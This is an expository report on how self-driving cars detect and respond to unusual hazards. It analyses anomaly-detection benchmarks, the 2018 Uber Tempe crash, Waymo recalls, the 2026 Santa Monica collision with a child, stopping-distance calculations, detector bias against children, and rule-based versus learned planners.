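A small FPR95 can still mean many false alarms. Suppose an image has 2 million normal pixels and an obstacle covering 2,000. At an FPR95 of 5%, the method correctly flags 1,900 obstacle pixels but also flags 100,000 normal ones. At 0.04%, the number of wrongly flagged pixels falls to 800.

These are results on SegmentMeIfYouCan, as Mu and colleagues and Delić and colleagues list them.

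| Method | Larger anomalies: AP / FPR95 (%) | Small obstacles: AP / FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |
| SAFe (2026) | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |

Progress has been similar on the older Lost and Found images in Fishyscapes, where AP rose from 36.6% for a 2021 method to 93.6% for the 2026 version of PixOOD. Vision-language methods have improved on these images but trail the best methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.5%, up from 46.0% for the system it builds on, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reaches 75.0% with prompts for unknown objects.

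The best evidence that the problem is not close to solved is in Delić and colleagues' own results on ISSU, a larger and newer benchmark. They list three earlier methods, RbA, UNO and EAM, that flag at most 0.5% of normal pixels on the small-obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. With training on Cityscapes, the same three flagged between 88% and 98% of normal pixels on ISSU's video obstacles. These methods rated some of the obstacles as more ordinary than almost everything else in the scene. SAFe flagged only 4.8%, but this rose to about 20% on ISSU's larger anomalies in video.

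A method can also score well on pixels while missing most of the objects. Suppose a test contains a nearby sofa covering 20,000 pixels and ten distant bricks covering 100 pixels each. A method that finds only the sofa flags 95% of the anomalous pixels but misses ten of the eleven objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore scores whole objects separately, but papers tend to present the pixel scores first.

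Lidar has had its own benchmark since 2025, when Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues published *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, with scans in which every unexpected object is labelled point by point. They came across some of the objects in traffic and placed others, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, themselves. Scores are much lower than for cameras. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an AP of 6.9% for a standard technique that compares the outputs of several networks. Zhang, Wang and Zuo's *ReinSeg* (November 2026) reached 35.7%, with an FPR95 of 10.6%. An average scan in their test has about 99,000 points, of which 45 are on an unexpected object. To catch 95% of these, their method also flags about 10,500 normal points.

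The system adds context from the camera images to each patch of lidar points. This context can change the numbers describing a point by at most 10% of their overall size. The system still did better than lidar alone when the camera images were removed or corrupted, which matters because driving into a low sun can degrade those images.

Lidar can score low on this benchmark and still detect a chair, because the benchmark tests whether a point is correctly identified as part of an unfamiliar object. It is much easier to detect that a chair is sticking up from the road, which is all an occupancy check requires. If the aim is to avoid hitting things, unfamiliarity may be the wrong thing to measure, except for objects too flat or thin to show up as occupied space.

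None of these scores measures needless braking. A detector that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If in one of every 10,000 the detector reports an object in the car's path that isn't there, the car gets three or four false alarms an hour. The obvious remedy is to wait until an object has persisted for, say, ten images. This removes most brief errors but delays the car's response by one second. Uber had built a one-second delay into its test cars by 2018.

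### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with a human operator at the wheel and Uber's own driving system, which used lidar, radar and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded.

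| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
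| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Wait ends; alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the system never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it deleted her tracking history. It then had no record of her moving towards the car's lane, so it predicted her path from the new label alone. If the label was vehicle or bicycle and she was in a lane, the system assumed she would probably continue along it. If the label was "other", the system treated her as stationary, because Uber's code assigned no goal to that type of object.

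Even with the correct label, the system might not have predicted that she would cross. Uber's code assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB says the design didn't consider jaywalkers. The system could still have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. Jaywalking is too common to be an edge case, and a rule-writer could easily have covered it.

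The last fault was that the system delayed emergency braking. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the system treated it as an emergency and withheld braking for one second. The delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert her. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after the delay, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

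The earlier errors contributed more to Herzberg's death than this delay, which people often blame. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, so even if the car had started braking without the delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have slowed by only about 8 mph. Stopping completely within those limits would have taken about 42 metres, which the car covered in its last 2.2 seconds. The car would have had just enough time to stop if the system had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, when it classified her as a "bicycle" moving along the next lane.

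The unstable labels came from the classifier, which is normally a learned component. A person pushing a bicycle combines two familiar classes in an unfamiliar way, and a classifier can easily switch between labels as the person moves. Hand-written rules deleted the tracking history, treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, left out pedestrians away from crosswalks, and delayed braking. A better classifier or a class-free tracker might have prevented this crash. The tracker would have followed a solid object moving steadily towards the car's lane without classifying it.

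The Tempe crash is weak evidence for or against hand-written rules. It doesn't show that rules can't cover unusual cases, because better rules were available. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid the impact. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own claim about a case its engineers had already studied closely.

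Simpler software might also have saved Herzberg. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

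The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

### A towed pickup, a utility pole and a chain

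Three Waymo recalls from 2024 and 2025 are a better test of a mature driverless system. They followed low-speed collisions with solid objects, in which Waymo reported no injuries. Waymo had already replaced the software that these recalls covered, so no cars had to be brought in for repair. Its later recalls, over flooded roads and closed freeways, concern where a car may drive.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Most vehicles move roughly in the direction they point, but the towed pickup did not. Because a pickup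 is a familiar object, this case was closer to the Tempe crash than to the sofa.

The second collision shows a drawback of running the same driving software in many cars. Every Waymo car with that software was likely to misjudge the pickup in the same way, whereas one human driver's mistake would be little evidence that the next driver would make it too. Waymo began updating the 444 affected cars nine days later.

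On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it struck a wooden utility pole at 8 mph, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a collision: the pole stood within the road, with no hard edge around it on the map; the perception system gave it a low damage score; it was in the car's intended path; and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. The system seems to have detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, which is a risk with any filter that lets a car ignore plastic bags and tall grass.

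Waymo changed the software and the map for 672 cars. The software update improved the response to "pole or pole-like permanent objects", and the map update added hard road edges near them. The map fix works only for permanent objects in places that Waymo has mapped correctly, so it would not help with a pole that had recently fallen into the road.

Collisions with chains and gates took longer to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and apparent traffic violations, some involving gates, chains and parked vehicles. It first cited seven collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo later reported nine more with similar barriers, the last in December 2024. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 cars, Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded. Waymo does not specify which,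 and it left the field for the cause blank.

Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on it when the investigation began. It released the last in a series of updates on 7 November 2024, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. Waymo says this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no figures. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the two recalls and its own analysis (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, Reuters).

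Each of these fixes covered more than one object: Waymo described the faults as involving vehicles under tow at an angle, pole-like permanent objects, and gate-like barriers. But each category closely follows the collisions that revealed it, and none is as broad as "anything solid in the car's path". The filings don't show whether engineers retrained a network, wrote a rule or moved a threshold, so how far each fix extends is unknown. The pole update may also help with a bollard or a fallen tree if it changed how the system scores damage in general, but if it applies only to poles, the next unusual object will need its own update.

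A later collision also suggests that detection was only part of the barrier problem. In July 2025, months after the update, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot entrance, then moved forward and touched it at 2 mph, according to a crash report to NHTSA (2025). The car had presumably detected the arm, since it stopped.

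## Slowing for a child who is not yet in view

To avoid a child running after a ball, a car has to slow down before its sensors can detect her. The car must infer from the ball that someone may be chasing it.

We can see how much the ball matters with some invented numbers. Suppose cars pass 10 million parked vehicles, and a child runs out from behind 100 of them. In five of those cases, a ball rolls out first. In another ten cases, a ball rolls out and nobody follows. Before a ball appears, the chance that a child will run out is one in 100,000, and braking for every parked vehicle would be absurd. Once a ball has appeared, the chance is five in 15, or one in three. But hitting the ball would do no damage, so a planner that only avoids damaging collisions with detected objects may not slow down.

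### How fast a car can go and still stop

A car's stopping distance has two parts. During the delay t before the brakes act, it keeps its speed v and covers vt. It then slows by a metres per second every second, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. The total is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

If a person appears at distance D, the car can stop only if d is no greater than D. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can still stop:

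v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

The table assumes hard braking at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. The half-second delay is meant to represent a quick automated system, and the longer delay a driver caught by surprise.

| Distance when the child appears | Highest speed, 0.5 s delay | Highest speed, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 13 mph | 7 mph |
| 10 m | 21 mph | 12 mph |
| 15 m | 27 mph | 17 mph |
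| 20 m | 32 mph | 21 mph |

Fast reactions help a lot, but at 20 mph even the quick system cannot stop before reaching a child who steps out 5 metres ahead.

Small differences in speed also matter more than they seem to, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. A car halfway through its braking distance still has 71% of its original speed. It loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so a car that has slightly too little room to stop can still hit hard.

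### What happened in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most complete account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera.

The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left and drove north on 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the same stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Suburban was between her and the approaching robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

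She had come from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its front when it reached her. Running at 3 metres a second, she would have covered another half metre in less than a fifth of a second. A slightly slower car might therefore have missed her without stopping.

The impact speed comes only from Waymo. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA lists 6 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but has not published an impact speed.

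NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also differs from the NTSB's account in describing the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB places the SUV in a queue of waiting traffic. Double parking outside a school would give a driver more warning, since it suggests that children are getting out, than a queue at a stop sign. The queue is probably right, because the NTSB had video and NHTSA was summarising early reports. But NHTSA also mentions other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby, so a driver would have had plenty of warning in either version.

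According to WRGA News, police said that there were no injuries and that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk, away from the guard. Waymo reported minor injuries, and the NTSB says the girl reported minor injuries and didn't need to be taken to hospital. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that witnesses called 911. Waymo and the NTSB say that Waymo called, though both may have done so, and the NTSB identifies Waymo's caller as a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan.

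The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15-mph school zone about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding in the zone moments before. That is far from certain. If the car took half a second to start braking and then braked at 8 metres per second squared, it was about 7 metres from the impact point when the girl appeared, or about 5 metres outside the zone. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in those 5 metres with ordinary acceleration, and it had recently turned from a stop sign.

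### Whether a careful driver would have done better

Waymo says that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It attributes this estimate to a "peer-reviewed model" without naming the model or giving its inputs. The model is probably NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes NIEON in detail. All four authors worked at Waymo.

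NIEON represents an always-attentive driver, which its authors say doesn't exist in the human population. The driver expects, for example, that the road ahead will stay clear, and reacts once enough evidence has accumulated against that expectation. Analysts mark when the surprising event begins and when it has become unmistakable, and a statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes converts the time between these two points into a response time. The simulated driver then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little over a quarter of a second, and may also swerve.

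The researchers tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts where a simulated Waymo car had to react urgently to someone else's mistake, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided ten. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model by 84%. Waymo ran these simulations of its own product, and 16 cases is a small sample, but the model represents an always-attentive driver, which is a high standard for comparison.

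Waymo's 14-mph claim is believable as a claim about reactions. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so the claim implies only that a human would start braking that much later than Waymo's car.

The exact figure is sensitive to when the simulated human brakes, though. Braking a tenth of a second earlier would have lowered the impact speed to about 12 mph, and braking a tenth of a second later would have raised it to 16. Since analysts decide when the surprising event begins, an outsider would need their timings and the video to check the result. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

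A larger problem is that the simulated human arrives at 17 mph because the Waymo car did. Scanlon and colleagues say they designed NIEON to measure only the emergency response, so it copies the car's behaviour up to the start of the conflict. They class "managing occlusions" and obeying the speed limit as conflict avoidance, which the model doesn't test. So if the 14 mph figure came from NIEON, it can't show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

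The robotaxi needed to be going only slightly slower to avoid hitting her. Over a given distance, constant braking reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced it by 17² − 6², or 253, so a car that began braking at the same point at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped in time. The real threshold was probably a little higher, because a slower car also travels less distance before its brakes act. If the robotaxi had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet, it would have stopped before reaching her.

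The same reasoning applies to a human driver. A driver who reacted and braked a quarter of a second later than Waymo's car, but approached 3 mph slower, at about 14 mph, would have hit the girl no harder than the car did. At a slightly lower speed, the driver would have stopped before hitting her.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of the school drop-off or taking another route. He argues more generally in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable is unconvincing if a careful driver would have responded earlier to the risk. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* presents the disagreement as a choice between two standards: the car did well compared with an average driver, but a professional such as a bus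 driver should have been going slower before the child appeared.

Koopman is right about what Waymo's comparison leaves out, but his claim also lacks a measurement. The car was already travelling 8 mph under the limit, and nobody appears to have published how fast careful drivers pass that queue on a school morning. Footage from the school's camera on ordinary days might help settle the question. Waymo's defence is weak if most parents drive past at 12 mph. If they drive past at 20, Koopman is asking for more than ordinary care, though that may still be reasonable to ask of a company with thousands of cars.

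In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model that could address the question, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with TU Delft, a Dutch university. The company says ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. It didn't mention Santa Monica in the announcement.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, including their intended behaviour in and around school zones, their adherence to speed limits and what the car did after the impact. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on 9 November, mentioned the evaluation but no outcome. The NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause when it released its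 account on 3 March.

### Ways to anticipate the child

The simplest approach is a hand-written rule that slows the car when a ball enters the road. Such a rule is quick and easy to test, but it covers only the cues its author listed. A riderless scooter rolling out of a driveway suggests a child just as strongly as a ball does, but it would not trigger the rule. Engineers can add scooters, dogs (which someone may be chasing) and feet visible under a parked car. Each addition also depends on a detector that can recognise it. Feet are especially difficult because a detector trained on whole pedestrians may not report them.

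In Santa Monica, the useful cues were the time, the place and the queue, not a ball. An engineer could have covered them with a rule that used a map and a clock to limit the car to 15 mph past stopped traffic near a school at drop-off time. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than four seconds over 200 metres. This rule is easy to write after the collision, but school drop-off is such a predictable hazard that a company could have written it before.

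A more general approach is to plan for what a hidden area might contain. The planner marks the parts of the scene that its sensors can't see, places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each one, and chooses a speed and position from which the car could respond safely if that pedestrian stepped out. It doesn't need to recognise a ball, scooter or dog, because a parked van blocking the view is enough to make it cautious. Formal safe-distance rules use similar reasoning about what other road users could do.

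The difficulty is deciding what the imaginary pedestrian is allowed to do. Suppose a child runs out at speed u and there is a sideways gap g between the parked vehicle and the car's path. She reaches that path after g/u seconds. In the worst case, the car would arrive at exactly that moment, so it has v × g/u metres in which to stop. Requiring vt + v²/(2a) to fit within that distance, and dividing by v, gives:

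v ≤ 2a(g/u − t)

With a child running at 3 metres a second, a half-second delay and the same hard braking, a 3-metre gap allows about 18 mph and a 2-metre gap only 6 mph. With a 1-metre gap, no speed is low enough, because the child reaches the car's path before the brakes act. A car that followed this rule strictly could never drive down a narrow street lined with parked cars.

Engineers therefore have to relax the rule. They might assume the child is walking, accept a low-speed impact in the worst case, or weight the risk by how likely a child is to be there. They can also have the car move sideways where there is room, which helps more than slowing down in this example because an extra metre of space triples the permitted speed. But a car that treats every parked vehicle alike will either crawl everywhere or drive too fast outside a school. Slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph throughout a 10-kilometre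 trip lengthens it from about 15 minutes to 25. To slow down only where it matters, the planner has to estimate how likely a child is to be there, and the cues become useful again for making that estimate.

Learned prediction can supply such an estimate. The predictors described earlier forecast the paths of objects the car has detected, so they give no forecast for a child behind a van. Developers can instead train a network to estimate whether someone will emerge from a hidden area, using recordings in which people later did. They can also train the whole system to copy drivers who slowed down. Neither method requires anyone to list the cues, and the network may learn that scooters, dogs and balls tend to precede people.

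How well this works should depend on how common the cue is. School drop-offs happen every weekday, so a large fleet can record thousands of them. In the invented example, only 15 balls appeared in 10 million chances, and only five had a child behind them. A network might learn from so few examples if it has also learned about balls and children from other data, but it might just as easily learn that a ball is small and unimportant. Many drivers don't slow down either, so a system trained to copy average drivers will tend to learn their standard rather than the professional one.

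Vision-language models learn from data outside driving, so they can connect a scooter with its missing rider, or a loose lead with a dog's owner, even if neither situation appears in any driving recording. They can also describe the hazard in words that engineers can inspect. However, they may describe hazards that aren't there, and a driving system may not act on the reasoning it states.

The time these models take to answer limits what they can contribute. If a model takes one second, a car at 17 mph travels 7.6 metres in the meantime, more than the estimated distance to the girl when she appeared. The model would be too slow to respond to a ball rolling out just ahead, but it could still recognise a school drop-off from half a block away and slow the car in advance, which is the kind of caution the Santa Monica incident required.

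Hidden-area reasoning seems the best foundation among these approaches because it fails least when a cue is unfamiliar. The car may not slow further for a scooter that nobody listed as a cue, but it will already have slowed for the hidden area, which gives it a chance to stop in time. Learned prediction or a language model can then adjust the speed for the street and the time of day. Letting either of them remove the precaution entirely because it predicts that no child is there would be riskier.

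### Whether detectors miss children more often

Once a child is in view, the car still has to detect her. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Martim Brandão examined how well 24 leading detectors from a standard pedestrian benchmark detected children compared with adults. He added age labels to the INRIA Person Dataset, an older collection of photographs with a few hundred people in its test set. All 24 detectors missed children more often than adults.

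Li, Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with far more data in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first released in 2023. They labelled 20,115 people by age in street images from existing driving datasets and tested eight detectors, some general-purpose, such as YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and others specialised for pedestrians, such as CSP and ALFNet. The detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points. The images and methods differ from Brandão's, so this is not an exact replication, but finding the same gap in a separate, larger set makes it unlikely that Brandão's result came from a quirk of the older photographs.

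Size probably explains part of the gap. A child 1.1 metres tall takes up as much height in an image as a 1.75-metre adult standing 1.6 times as far away, and small figures are harder to detect. Children are also rarer in street images, so detectors have fewer examples to learn from. Better training data could help with the second cause, but children will always be smaller. They are also easier to hide, because a nine-year-old's head usually doesn't show above an ordinary saloon car, while an adult's does.

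These miss rates don't apply directly to a robotaxi. The researchers tested detectors on single camera images, using models trained on public datasets. A robotaxi's cameras capture the same child in many successive images, and the car may also have lidar and radar. Its private software is trained on far more data. If a detector missed a child in 40% of single images and its errors were independent, it would miss her in five consecutive images about 1% of the time. The true figure would be higher because the errors aren't independent: an awkward pose or a cluttered background persists from one image to the next.

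Even a brief miss can matter at close range. In the estimate above, a quarter of a second made the difference between an impact at 6 mph and one at 14 mph. A system that processes ten images a second handles two or three in that time.

Waymo's account suggests that detection worked in Santa Monica, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often detection fails. In PE26001, NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, but the space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

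## What hand-written rules cover and where they fail

The usual argument that hand-written rules can never keep up with the long tail applies mainly to one kind of rule.

### Three kinds of rule

Engineers write a situation rule for a named case, such as a ball entering the road. A general limit, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, applies wherever the car is. A monitor checks whether the car is still fit to drive, and stops or restricts it if it isn't. Monitors include degradation detection and checks that the car is still inside its operational design domain.

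The number of situation rules grows quickly as conditions are added. Suppose the right response depends on n conditions that are each true or false and vary independently, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether a worker is directing traffic. There are 2^n combinations, so ten conditions give 1,024, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. No team could write a separate response for each.

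The work is smaller than that figure suggests, because most combinations don't need their own rule. "Stop at a red light" applies in the dark and in the rain. Combinations are still difficult when a situation calls for an exception to a rule, for instance when a police officer waves the car through the red light or an ambulance behind it needs room. Thirty situation rules form 435 pairs, and the rules in any pair might require incompatible actions in the same scene. A team could review all the pairs, but there are also 4,060 groups of three.

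A general limit avoids this growth because it ignores most of the conditions. The car needs the same gap behind a lorry whether the lorry carries gravel or sofas. Monitors avoid it because many causes lead to the same fault. Sun, dust and a plastic bag can all blind a camera, and one response can cover all three. But a general rule can still be bad, like the one-second braking delay in Uber's Tempe car, which applied to every emergency.

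### A safe distance, written as a formula

The best-known set of general limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Self-driving Cars* (2017) by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems. RSS reduces the duty of care to five principles. A car must not hit the vehicle in front or cut in recklessly. It must give way even to someone who has wrongly taken its right of way, and be cautious where its view is limited. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one.

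Each principle needs a mathematical definition before a computer can apply it. For following another vehicle, RSS asks how large the gap must be for the car to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The minimum gap d is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. These are the symbols, with values for two vehicles travelling at 72 km/h.

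| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s |
| w | Speed of the vehicle in front | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest it might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Braking it guarantees to apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking by the vehicle in front | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the car behind is still accelerating when the car in front brakes. The car behind covers 10.25 metres during its response time and reaches 21 metres a second. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The car in front needs 20²/16, or 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap falls below that, RSS requires the car behind to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again.

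The minimum gap depends largely on the numbers engineers choose. If the car is guaranteed to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap falls from 40 metres to 22. A shorter gap suits busy traffic better, since other drivers will often move into a 40-metre space, but the car may be unable to brake that hard on a wet road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) concludes that a car needs to account for factors such as slope and road friction for the guarantee to hold. The formula also assumes that the vehicle in front can only slow down by braking, but a lorry that hits a bridge support stops much faster.

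Under these assumptions, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying the RSS rules won't cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone obeyed them. The first guarantee covers only crashes the car would be responsible for, so someone else can still run into it.

The guarantee also depends on correct perception. Suppose the vehicle in front is stationary, but the car's tracker reports that it is moving at 20 metres a second. The required gap should be 65 metres, but the formula gives 40. If the car started its response at 40 metres and then braked at the guaranteed 4 metres per second squared, it would hit the vehicle at about 51 km/h without breaking the rule as its computer applied it. If the detector misses the vehicle completely, the car calculates no required gap for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem and propose independent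 sensing systems that are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

So RSS, like any general limit, covers the sofa in the lane only if the car detects something solid there. It also gives little guidance on where the car should go, since a parked car satisfies every distance limit. Choosing a path requires a planner, and researchers have tested whether engineers can write a good one by hand.

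### Rule-based and learned planners in simulation

In 2023, a simple hand-written planner beat learned planners on nuPlan, a benchmark that the robotaxi developer Motional built from more than a thousand hours of recorded driving in four cities. In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, a planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds at a time and receives a score from 0 to 100 for avoiding crashes, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car using a simple formula.

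*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning method. Its rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate plans from the centre line of the lane it should follow, combining five target speeds with three sideways positions up to a metre apart. It assumes everyone else will keep their current speed and direction, simulates each candidate for a few seconds, scores the outcomes and picks the best. If even the best plan leads to a crash within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

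The table includes an even simpler rule-based planner, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's output matches what the recorded human driver did.

| Planner | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 53 | 50 | 82 |
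| PlanCNN (learned) | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| IDM (rules) | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 92 | 42 |

PDM-Closed almost matched the recorded human driving, which scored 94 in replayed traffic. Urban Driver drove far worse than PDM-Closed, even though it was far better at predicting what the human would do. A planner that copies people can drift slightly off course, reach positions that no human driver in its data reached, and then drift further, whereas PDM-Closed keeps returning to the centre line.

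This is good evidence that rules can handle ordinary driving, but it makes them look more capable than they are. PDM-Closed scores its candidates with criteria very similar to the benchmark's own, so it was effectively designed to optimize the benchmark score. The simulator also gives every planner an accurate list of the objects around it, so the test excludes perception errors.

Most nuPlan scenes are also ordinary. Hallgarten and another group introduced a harder test, interPlan, in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). They altered nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, crash sites, jaywalking pedestrians, badly parked cars and lane changes in dense traffic. PDM-Closed's score fell to about 42 out of 100, and the established learned planners they tested did worse. PDM-Closed, which is rule-based, can move only a metre from its centre line, so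 when something blocks the whole lane, it stops and stays there.

The best system in that study was a hybrid in which a language model chose the manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, and a rule-based planner worked out how to carry it out. This result doesn't strongly favour either hand-written rules or learned models, but it suggests that PDM-Closed was limited more by having no way to decide to leave its lane than by poor control of the car.

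Learned planners have improved a lot since then. One of the strongest is Diffusion Planner, which Zheng, Liang and colleagues published in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025). They tested it alone and with a rule-based step that refines its output.

| nuPlan test | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner alone | Diffusion Planner with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, replayed traffic | 93 | 90 | 94 |
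| Ordinary scenes, reacting traffic | 92 | 83 | 93 |
| Hard scenes, replayed traffic | 65 | 76 | 79 |
| Hard scenes, reacting traffic | 75 | 69 | 82 |

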